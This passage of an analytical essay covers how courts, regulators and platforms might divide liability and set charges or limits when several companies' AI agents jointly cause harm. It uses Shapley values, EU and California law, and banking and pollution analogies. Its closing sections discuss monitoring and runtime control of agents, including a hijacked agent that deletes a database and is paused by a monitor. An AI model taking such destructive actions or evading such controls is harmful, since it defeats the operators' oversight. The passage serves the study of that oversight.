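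| Rule | What the cold store collects | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $100,000 from A | A's operator, whose $50,000 claim against B is worthless |
| Proportionate | $50,000 from A | The cold store loses $50,000 |
| Market-share | $50,000 from A and $8,300 from C | The cold store loses $41,700 |

Market-share liability fits this example badly because it charges C for an outage that would have happened without C, even though the facts are known. It would make more sense if twenty companies ran copies of one agent, one copy deleted a customer's files, and nobody could tell from the logs which one.

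The choice between the first two rules depends mainly on who should bear the risk that a defendant goes bankrupt. A fairly large defendant can protect itself by checking its partners' finances or buying insurance, while the cold store may not even know which agents use the service. But joint liability can be harsh on a company with a small share of the fault.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gives another reason for joint liability. Mock jurors shifted some of the blame from a generative AI system to its user, which could leave victims with less if the user can't pay. The paper therefore proposes joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users. Its results suggest that jurors would not find an innocent deployer at fault just so the victim gets paid. The proposal does not help victims of emergent harm if nobody was negligent.

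### The Shapley value in court

The company that pays the victim will want to recover part of the money from the others, so the parties need to determine each one's share. In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) proposed using a weighted Shapley value, in which the weights reflect misconduct. In a later paper, they argue that courts already divide some losses this way.

The main example is an English case from 2001. A Barclays Bank employee, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, fell in the bank's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled for the whole £165,953 and claimed a contribution from the hospital trust.

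The Court of Appeal valued the harm from the fall at £53,945, which the bank bore alone. The other £112,008 came from the amputation, which would not have happened without both the fall and the bad advice. The court assigned 25% of this second part to the bank and 75% to the trust, so in total the bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006. An unweighted Shapley value would have split the second part equally, leaving the bank with £109,949 and the trust with £56,004.

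The same method works for a chain of agents. Suppose agent A corrupts a price list, which costs $30,000. Agent B places orders from the list, which costs another $40,000, and agent C ships the goods, which costs another $30,000. Each new loss depends on all the earlier mistakes, so with equal weights:

- C pays a third of the last loss, or $10,000.
- B pays a third of the last loss and half of the second, or $30,000.
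- A pays a third of the last loss, half of the second and all of the first, or $60,000.

Ferey and Dehez call a division unobjectionable if every group of parties pays at least the damage it would have caused alone, and no more than the damage it added. In a chain, these conditions prevent a court from charging C for losses that happened before C acted. In case one of the overloaded service, they require C to pay nothing but allow any split between A and B, so the court has to rely entirely on A and B's relative fault. In case two, no division satisfies the conditions. Each agent added nothing to the damage the other two would have caused, so none should pay, but the payments have to total $100,000. The Shapley value still gives three equal shares, but each company can object that the outage would have happened without it.

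The theory's agreement with the Barclays case is also weaker evidence than it seems. With two parties in sequence, any division that charges the first party for at least the first injury matches some pair of weights. So almost any sensible judgment would fit the theory, and the theory doesn't explain why the bank's weight was 25% rather than 40%.

The method is also limited by the evidence it needs. A chain of three agents requires only three figures, one for each new loss, but other kinds of joint harm require an estimate of the harm every group would have done. Ferey and Dehez give the example of workers exposed to asbestos by several companies, where a court might have to use medical models of how exposure affects risk. Replays could provide the figures for AI agents, but someone would still have to choose the assumptions behind them. A's share in case one was 50, 0 or 33.3, depending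 on what an agent outside the group was assumed to do. Each company's expert would presumably choose the assumption that suited the client, unless a contract or a published rule had already specified one.

*Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* proposes using the Shapley value to divide compensation among cartel members that jointly owe it to their victims. This seems a good use of the method because the victims do not have to wait for the calculation, and the companies arguing over it know more than the victims about what each company did.

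### Why fair shares can discourage care

Suppose that in case one, A's operator could have prevented the outage by spending $70,000 to move work elsewhere, and B's operator could have done so for $80,000. Either would have been worthwhile, since the outage cost $100,000. But if the operators expected to split that cost equally, each would have saved only $50,000 by preventing the outage, so neither would have acted.

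If each instead had to pay the full harm that its own restraint would have prevented, at least one of them would have a reason to act. But if both failed to act, they would together owe $200,000 for a loss of $100,000. Under the same rule, the bank in the Barclays case would pay £165,953 and the hospital trust £112,008, a total of £277,961. Ferey and Dehez prefer shares that add up to the loss, and acknowledge that these may not give the best incentives. The payments can also be too low. In case two, no agent could have prevented the outage alone, so each would owe nothing.

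Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this problem for teams whose members share what they produce. He found that members have an incentive to do too little, and that somebody has to run a payment scheme that does not balance the budget. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. For payment rules that change smoothly with output, it goes as follows:

1. At the best level of effort for the team, a little more effort by any member adds exactly as much output as it costs that member.
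2. A member will choose this level only if the member receives the whole value of the added output. Each member's payment must therefore rise by $1 when output rises by $1.
3. With n members, total payments must then rise by $n. But if the members share the output exactly, total payments can rise by only $1.

Border also proves the result for rules that jump at a threshold. Applied to harm, the result means that each of three operators would have to lose $1 when the total harm rises by $1, although $1 is enough to compensate the victims. A regulator or a fund could keep the other $2. Ordinary damages can't include that extra $2, because they go to the victim and are supposed to match the loss.

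The theorem assumes that nobody can observe each member's effort, only the team's total output. A court with good records could decide that A's operator had a duty to move its work, because it could prevent the outage more cheaply than B's operator. If the court would hold A's operator liable for the whole $100,000 for failing to do so, the operator would spend the $70,000, and nobody would owe damages. Records of what each agent did could therefore improve incentives more than a better formula for dividing losses.

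The companies could also solve the problem by contract. If B paid A $30,000 to move the work, A would spend a net $40,000, and both would do better than if they each paid $50,000 for the outage. Gabison and Xian see a role for contracts between AI providers and users, once the law has made clear who is liable. A contract could work for two companies that know each other, but 95 strangers on a shared server are unlikely to agree on one.

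### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, even if they were not negligent. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date one day earlier. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products. Each member state has to put the new rules into its own law, but Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on December 4 that Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill.

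ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, but not purely financial losses. The cold store therefore could not use it to recover the value of its food, but a family whose home freezer failed in the same outage perhaps could.

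The directive's text, as published by Lexaris, requires courts to consider how other products might foreseeably affect a product, including through connections between them. An agent that is safe by itself could therefore be defective because it predictably causes trouble when connected to others. This is probably the directive's most useful provision for emergent harm, although courts still have to decide how much interaction a manufacturer should expect.

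If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party also contributed. A company that pays can try to recover money from the others under national law, but the directive gives no formula for their shares. A larger manufacturer that builds a small software company's component into its product can waive this right against that company by contract, and may then bear the whole loss even if the component caused the damage.

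The rules on evidence could matter even more. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions. They would help a victim facing three companies with incomplete logs, but the disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendants have, and a platform that is not a defendant may hold the most important records.

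The directive also leaves out some cases. It mainly covers manufacturers and sellers, so a company that only uses somebody else's agent will usually face claims under national law instead. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. That could exclude agents that cause harm during internal tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss a debate that included such tests.

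A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while centre-right members argued that the EU's AI Act was enough.

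California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). They can still dispute causation or foreseeability and present evidence that others were at fault. The operators of A, B and C could therefore still blame one another, though not their agents' autonomy. Srinivasan suggests that legislators add a rule for harm across several companies' agents, such as a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears the main responsibility. That could work for a delegated task, but not for the overloaded service, which has no orchestrator.

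The court decisions so far concern simpler situations. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German ruling that a medical practice was liable for what its website's chatbot told consumers. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, in line with a Canadian decision from 2024. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a US appeals court ruled in August 2026 that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in claiming that Perplexity's AI agents had violated a computer-crime law by accessing customer accounts. None of these courts had to divide a loss among several interacting AI systems, so how to do that still seems to be an open question.

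### Whether a cascade has a proximate cause

Srinivasan's point about missing handoff records concerns evidence, and better logs could solve the problem. Missing records do not mean that a cascade among well-behaved agents has no proximate cause and that nobody can therefore be liable for it.

Even with perfect logs, the broader claim is doubtful. In case one, A and B were both but-for causes, and an overload is a foreseeable result of heavy traffic. Later actions by others don't necessarily break the chain of causation either. In the Barclays case, the hospital's negligence didn't end the bank's responsibility for the amputation, because the bank's negligence had brought the employee to the hospital.

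The missing element is more likely to be a breach. If every operator took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails even when the court knows exactly how the harm happened. But an operator can be careless even if its agent follows its specification. Engineers already know that retries prolong many outages, so an operator who sets no limit on them may be careless even if the retry rule looks sensible for one agent. As such failures become better known, courts will probably expect operators to take more precautions.

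The claim is more convincing for a new kind of cascade that depends on an unusual combination of agents, because no operator may have been able to foresee it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also notes that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, which people use to select a few causes from many connected ones. Two juries given the same log could therefore name different companies as the cause.

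There are three main ways to compensate victims when no operator was careless:

Under **strict liability**, operators pay for harm their agents cause, even if they took reasonable care. Nobody has to prove a breach, and in case one A and B would have to pay. Causation still matters, so case two would need a rule for harms with more causes than were needed to produce them. Operators might also avoid useful activities for fear of paying for other people's agents. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, suggest a related approach, in which everyone involved is liable unless they can prove they owed no duty of care. They acknowledge that it might discourage innovation.

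Under joint liability with later contribution claims, the victim collects from one company, and the companies settle their shares afterwards. This protects victims when one of the companies is bankrupt and keeps them out of long disputes over shares, but it works only if at least one company is liable in the first place, through strict liability or on some other ground. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) compares a group of agents to a firm, which can be liable as one entity for what its employees do together. The comparison is reasonable for a team of agents that one company assembled, but less convincing for agents whose owners have never dealt with one another.

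Ordinary liability insurance pays only what the insured company legally owes, so making it compulsory protects victims if the liable company goes bankrupt, but not if nobody is found liable. A fund can pay without deciding who caused the harm. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who can't collect from anyone. But it describes these schemes as covering damage from defective products, so a fund for cascades without a defect would need its own legal basis.

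Strict and joint liability seem reasonable for agents on a shared service where records can identify the companies that contributed. A fund is better for harms with hundreds of small contributors, where the legal costs of finding each share might exceed the loss. Equal payments would give operators little reason to be careful, so they should depend at least partly on risk.

### What a risk score can prove

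Ferey and Dehez distinguish prospective from retrospective causation, which are easy to confuse in the earlier parts of a case. An action is a prospective cause if it made harm more likely, and a retrospective cause if this particular harm would not have happened without it. A risk score concerns prospective causation at best, while a claim for damages usually requires retrospective causation.

Suppose an agent raises the chance of an outage in any month from 2% to 3%. If an outage happens, the chance that the agent caused it is one in three. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so on this evidence the operator would owe nothing for any outage, even though the agent causes a third of them. If the agent raised the chance from 2% to 5%, the operator might have to pay for every outage, including the 40% that would have happened anyway. Charging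 the operator in proportion to the risk its agent added would be more accurate over many outages, but it would require a different legal rule.

Delta CoVaR and MES are even weaker evidence, because they measure co-movement, not how much an agent raises the risk. An agent with a high score may not have been running on the day of the event. To determine what caused a particular event, a court needs the logs from that event and, if possible, re-runs with the agent's actions changed.

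A score could still help prove a breach. If a platform warned an operator that its agent's retries posed a high risk to the service, and the operator ignored the warning, the operator would struggle to claim that the overload was unforeseeable. A score might also make a claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure of the logs. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging a developer by an AI system's characteristics when it was deployed, and a user by how they acted given those characteristics. A score that both parties had seen before the event could be part of the evidence.

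But this use of scores gives operators a reason not to calculate them, since an operator who never measures the risk leaves no record of having ignored it. A law could require platforms to calculate the scores and send them to operators, or it could let courts count the lack of a reasonable risk assessment against an operator, much as courts presume a defect under the EU directive when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

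## Using shares to slow or charge agents

A platform whose service is about to overload has to act before a court could divide the damages. It can limit the agents or charge their operators. A limit, such as a rate cap, a pause or a removed permission, restricts what an agent may do. A charge makes the operator pay but leaves the agent free to act.

In case one of the overloaded service, A sends a load of 60, B sends 50, C sends 10, and the service fails above 100. Suppose that delaying a unit of load costs B's operator $1 and the other two operators $5 each. If the platform charges $2 per unit, B holds back and the others pay, and the platform doesn't need to know what a delay costs anyone. But B holds back all 50 units when 20 would have been enough. If the platform had guessed 50 cents instead, nobody would have held back and the service would have failed.

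A cap on total load prevents the failure however much operators lose from delays, but the platform has to choose whose work to delay. Limits therefore suit harm that rises sharply at a threshold or occurs within seconds, while charges suit harm that grows gradually, where operators have time to respond and know best which of their work can wait.

### Which agent to slow

To choose which agent to slow, the platform needs to know how much harm slowing each one now would avoid, and what the delay would cost. Slowing either A or B by 20 units prevents the whole failure, while stopping C prevents none of it. A and B have equal Shapley values, but slowing A costs $100 and slowing B costs $20, so the platform should slow B.

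That is true even if A started the trouble by sending twice the load it had reserved. The platform can slow B now and bill A's operator for the $20 afterwards.

How much harm a limit prevents depends on what happens to the delayed work. If the server rejects B's requests, B may send them again and raise the load. If B's tasks go back to a common queue, A may pick them up, and slowing B achieves nothing. Making an agent wait before it sends a request is therefore safer than rejecting the request. It is also safer to try the limit in a test system first.

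### Capital for the bank that contributes least

Bluhm and Krahnen found a similar gap between contribution and remedy in their simulated network of three banks. They computed each bank's contribution to the failures with a Shapley-type measure and set its charge in proportion. Separately, they searched for the smallest capital injections that would keep failures to at most 36% of the system with 97% probability.

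| Bank | Share of the charge | Share of the extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 21% |
| 2 | 32% | 42% |
| 3 | 36% | 37% |

Bank 2 contributes slightly less than bank 1, but should get twice as much capital. Bank 1 has lent money to bank 2, so capital in bank 2 stops losses from spreading. Capital does much less to reduce the harm that comes from a bank's size, which makes up much of what banks 1 and 3 contribute.

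Bluhm and Krahnen then generated 1,000 random systems. The correlation between a bank's contribution and the capital it should get averaged 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.67. Unrelated random numbers for three banks would give correlations that average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so a bank's contribution barely predicted how much capital it should get.

The model is small, its shocks are extreme (without extra capital, 99% of the system in the table fails on average), and its banks don't change their behaviour in response to the charge. But those details don't seem to affect the main point, which is that a charge is meant to discourage harm and capital is meant to contain it. An operator of AI agents might likewise charge the agents that send bad data, but put the spare capacity and extra checks at the agent that passes the data to everyone else.

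### A tax on each loan

A bank can't always control its contribution to systemic risk. For example, it doesn't decide who buys its bonds. It can decide whom to borrow from, however, and Poledna and Thurner (2014), in *Elimination of systemic risk in financial networks*, proposed a tax on that decision:

Tax on a loan = rate × rise in the expected systemic loss due to the loan

The expected systemic loss is the network's total value multiplied by the sum, over all banks, of each bank's probability of failure times its DebtRank. A loan that doesn't raise this loss is tax-free.

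Suppose the network is worth 1,000 and the borrower has a 2% chance of failing. One lender owes money to many other banks, so borrowing from it would raise the borrower's DebtRank from 0.10 to 0.13 and the expected loss by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.6. Another lender has few debts, so borrowing from it would raise the DebtRank only to 0.11 and the expected loss by 0.2. If both lenders charge the same interest, the tax makes borrowing from the second one cheaper.

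Poledna and Thurner tested the tax in a simulated economy of 20 banks, 100 firms and 1,300 households, and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. They compared the tax with no tax and with a flat tax on every loan between banks.

| Rule | Largest cascade of bank failures | Lending between banks |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | All 20 banks | Normal |
| Flat tax of 0.2% of each loan | About the same | Much lower |
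| Tax of 2% of the added expected loss | Less than half as large | Almost normal |

The risk-based tax worked because banks switched lenders for the same loans. A flat tax gives them no reason to switch. *Incentivizing Resilience in Financial Networks* (2016) supports this with a mathematical argument that a flat tax reduces lending but barely reduces systemic risk.

In their main test, Poledna and Thurner charged only 2% of the estimated harm. When they charged the full amount, the system became even safer, but lending fell a lot. Presumably, a small price difference is enough to move a bank to a safer lender, while a full charge also discourages loans that have no safer alternative. The best charge can therefore be far below the harm the attribution method assigns.

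The simulated banks always took the cheapest offer, and the authority that set the tax knew every debt and every bank's capital. A real authority would miss some links, and banks would have a reason to move their borrowing to those. A platform for AI agents would miss fewer links if all the traffic went through its own servers. It could charge a little for calls to a busy copy of a tool and nothing for calls to an idle one, which would spread the load without reducing the work done.

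### When nobody knows who did what

Sometimes an overseer can measure the total harm but not how much each agent contributed. Environmental economists face this problem with farm runoff, where a regulator can measure the pollution in a river but not how much came from each farm. *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson, 1988) proposed a solution that economists now call an ambient charge. As Karp describes it, each firm pays a tax on every unit of the total pollution, whoever produced it.

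Suppose three agents together exceed a limit by 20 units, and each excess unit causes harm of 2, so the total harm is 40. Under an ambient charge, each agent pays for the total harm, so the overseer collects 120.

The scheme deliberately charges agents 80 more than the loss because, by Holmstrom's result, shares that add up to the loss give members too little incentive. Under this scheme, an agent that cuts one unit lowers its own bill by 2, which is exactly the harm it prevents, so it will make any cut that costs it less than 2.

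There are several objections to the scheme:

- **It is unfair.** An agent that kept to its allocation pays 40, as does the agent that sent all 20 extra units. With 95 agents instead of three, the same harm of 40 would raise 3,800.
- **Agents can collude.** If the three operators decide together, each unit they cut saves them 6 between them. They would then make cuts that cost up to 6 to prevent harm of 2, which wastes useful work. If the scheme also paid a reward for staying below the limit, they could cut back together just to collect it.
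- **Careful agents may leave.** An agent that gains 30 from the service and pays 40 for other agents' excess is better off elsewhere. The agents that remain could be the ones that caused the problem.
- **The bill depends on how the overseer counts.** If each agent pays, an operator can halve its bill by merging two agents into one. Charging each operator once avoids this.

One way to reduce the unfairness is to charge the group only if it misses its target. Segerson and Wu (2006) found that the threat of such a tax can lead polluters to make the cheapest set of cuts voluntarily. But whether that is the only stable outcome depends on how the regulator designs the tax and whether it can apply the tax retroactively.

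Another option is to charge for something observable that tends to produce the harm. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003) lists taxes on inputs among the alternatives. Farms could be charged for the fertiliser they use, and operators of agents for the number of copies they run or the number of retries their settings allow.

Most shared servers record who sent each request, so a platform can usually charge for load directly and doesn't need an ambient charge. An ambient charge is more useful when the records don't identify the source, such as when many agents edit a shared file under one account and errors slowly accumulate in the file. Even there, I expect it to work only for a small group of operators who can all see that their own restraint lowers the bill.

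### Charges and limits on learning agents

A charge also does nothing unless the agent or its operator responds to it. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tested charges and limits on simulated agents that learn by trial and error. In one task, the agents repeatedly ask for part of a limited resource, and taking close to the maximum counts as a violation. The method detects when behaviour is getting worse, scores how responsible each agent is likely to be, and intervenes against those with the highest scores.

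To estimate responsibility, the method links two recorded events if the first helps predict the second. It then finds every chain of links from an agent's action to the harmful event. A chain of one link has a weight of 0.8, a chain of two has 0.8² = 0.64, and so on. An agent's score is its share of the total weight. If A's action led to the harm directly and B's led to it through one other event, A scores 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.64) = 56% and B scores 44%. These scores are quick to compute and add up to 100%. But because the links are based on prediction, two agents that react to the same shock at different speeds could appear to influence each other.

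The method's charge subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward, in proportion to its score. Its limit overrides the agent's choice when the agent is about to break the rule. These are the results for 50 agents, none of them malicious:

| Intervention | Violation rate | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 2.449 |
| Charge only | 75.4% | 2.449 |
| Limit only | 62.7% | 2.475 |
| Charge and limit | 62.6% | 2.475 |
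| Fixed cap on every agent | 0% | 2.600 |

In this test, the limit produced nearly all of the benefit and the charge had no measurable effect, although Alqithami concludes that local penalties in proportion to responsibility are sufficient to contain the harm. The charge may have been too small, since the paper's proof requires the penalty to exceed what an agent can gain by breaking the rule.

The fixed cap did best and needed no attribution. This fits the targeting rule that a control should usually apply to everyone if it imposes little burden. But the comparison favours the cap, because a violation here is a single agent taking too much, which a cap on each agent prevents by construction. Such a cap is much harder to write when every request is reasonable and only the combination does harm.

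*Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the configurations tested. The larger study's results were more modest. The full method lowered the violation rate in 96% of 324 settings, but the median reduction was 11.9%. In a separate test with 500 agents and no attackers, the reduction was only 1.5%.

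The attribution results looked better. When a tenth of the agents were attackers, the highest-scoring agent was an attacker 97% of the time, excluding cases where the method produced no score. This is encouraging for finding saboteurs, but an agent that deliberately misbehaves is probably easier to identify than one of many ordinary agents whose requests add up to an overload.

### Pausing everyone

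A stock exchange can stop a crash without working out who is causing it. Its circuit breaker pauses all trading when prices fall too far, as happened for five seconds in the flash crash. A platform could likewise pause all its agents when the total load or error rate crosses a threshold.

Whether a pause helps depends on what people needed to do during it. Bluhm and Krahnen expect a halt to have an ambiguous effect on banks, because it stops the spiral of forced sales and falling prices but also prevents a bank short of capital from selling assets to save itself. Similarly, pausing every agent on the jammed server would stop the retries but also delay the hospital delivery. The platform could exempt a few urgent tasks, provided operators can't label everything urgent.

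A known threshold can also make a halt happen sooner. Traders who expect a pause have a reason to sell before it starts, and their selling pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. On January 4, 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. On both that day and January 7, the market fell 5%, paused, and reached 7% within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. These falls are consistent with a rush to sell but don't prove there was one, since prices were already falling and might have reached 7% anyway.

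AI agents could rush to beat a cutoff faster than people could. If agents know that a server pauses everyone at a load of 100, then at 95 each of them has a reason to send its next hour's requests immediately. Slowing all agents a little at 80 and more at 90 would weaken that incentive, because they would lose access gradually. Access would also need to return gradually after a pause, since the delayed requests could otherwise all arrive at once.

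### Harm that nobody can undo

Limits also have to take effect in time. Nagaraj and Lee describe this as a race in which detecting and reacting to a problem must take less time than the problem takes to reach the safety limit. In the simulated queue, the surge takes only about nine seconds to build a backlog long enough to cause retries. A monitor that checks the queue once a minute is too slow to prevent this, however accurate its checks are.

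For some actions there is no race to win. Nagaraj and Lee consider an irreversible event, such as sending a payment or deleting a production database, and make two main assumptions. The event takes no time, and its chance of happening depends only on which actions are available to the agent, not on anything the overseer does while the agent runs. With a constant rate, the probability that it happens within a given time is:

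Probability = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

If the chance of an irreversible event is 0.1% a day, the chance of one within a year is 31%, regardless of how many monitors there are or how strict their alarms are. Taking away permissions before the agent starts could lower the daily chance. If it fell to 0.01%, the chance over a year would be 3.6%. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only such preventive measures help against irreversible events. They point out that trading firms already take such measures by blocking oversized orders before they reach the exchange.

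The mathematics is correct, but the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. If nothing the overseer does at runtime can change the rate, no runtime policy can lower the probability. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result depends on this assumption and defend it by arguing that a controller learns of an instantaneous event only when it happens, which is too late.

That argument rules out reacting to the event itself, but not reacting to a warning. Suppose an attacker takes over an agent, which then has a 1% chance per minute of deleting the database. If nobody notices for an hour, the probability of deletion is 45%. If a monitor detects strange behaviour after five minutes and pauses the agent, the probability is about 5%. Nagaraj and Lee's own examples of runtime controls include revoking an agent's permissions, which changes the actions available to it. Their result therefore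 seems right for an agent that behaves normally until one disastrous command, but too pessimistic for one that shows signs of trouble first.

The assumption that the event takes no time also depends partly on design. Nagaraj and Lee agree that their result fails if there is a delay between starting an action and the point of no return, and that runtime control becomes more useful as the delay grows. They count a mandatory delay or a confirmation step as prevention because someone has to build it in beforehand. But a delay does little unless a monitor or a person checks the action before the delay ends, so prevention and runtime control often depend on each other.

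An operator could therefore identify which of its agents' irreversible actions can wait. A deleted database can stay recoverable for a day, and a large payment can wait an hour for approval. An order to buy stock at the current price can't wait that long, so the operator has to set a firm maximum order size before the agent starts trading.
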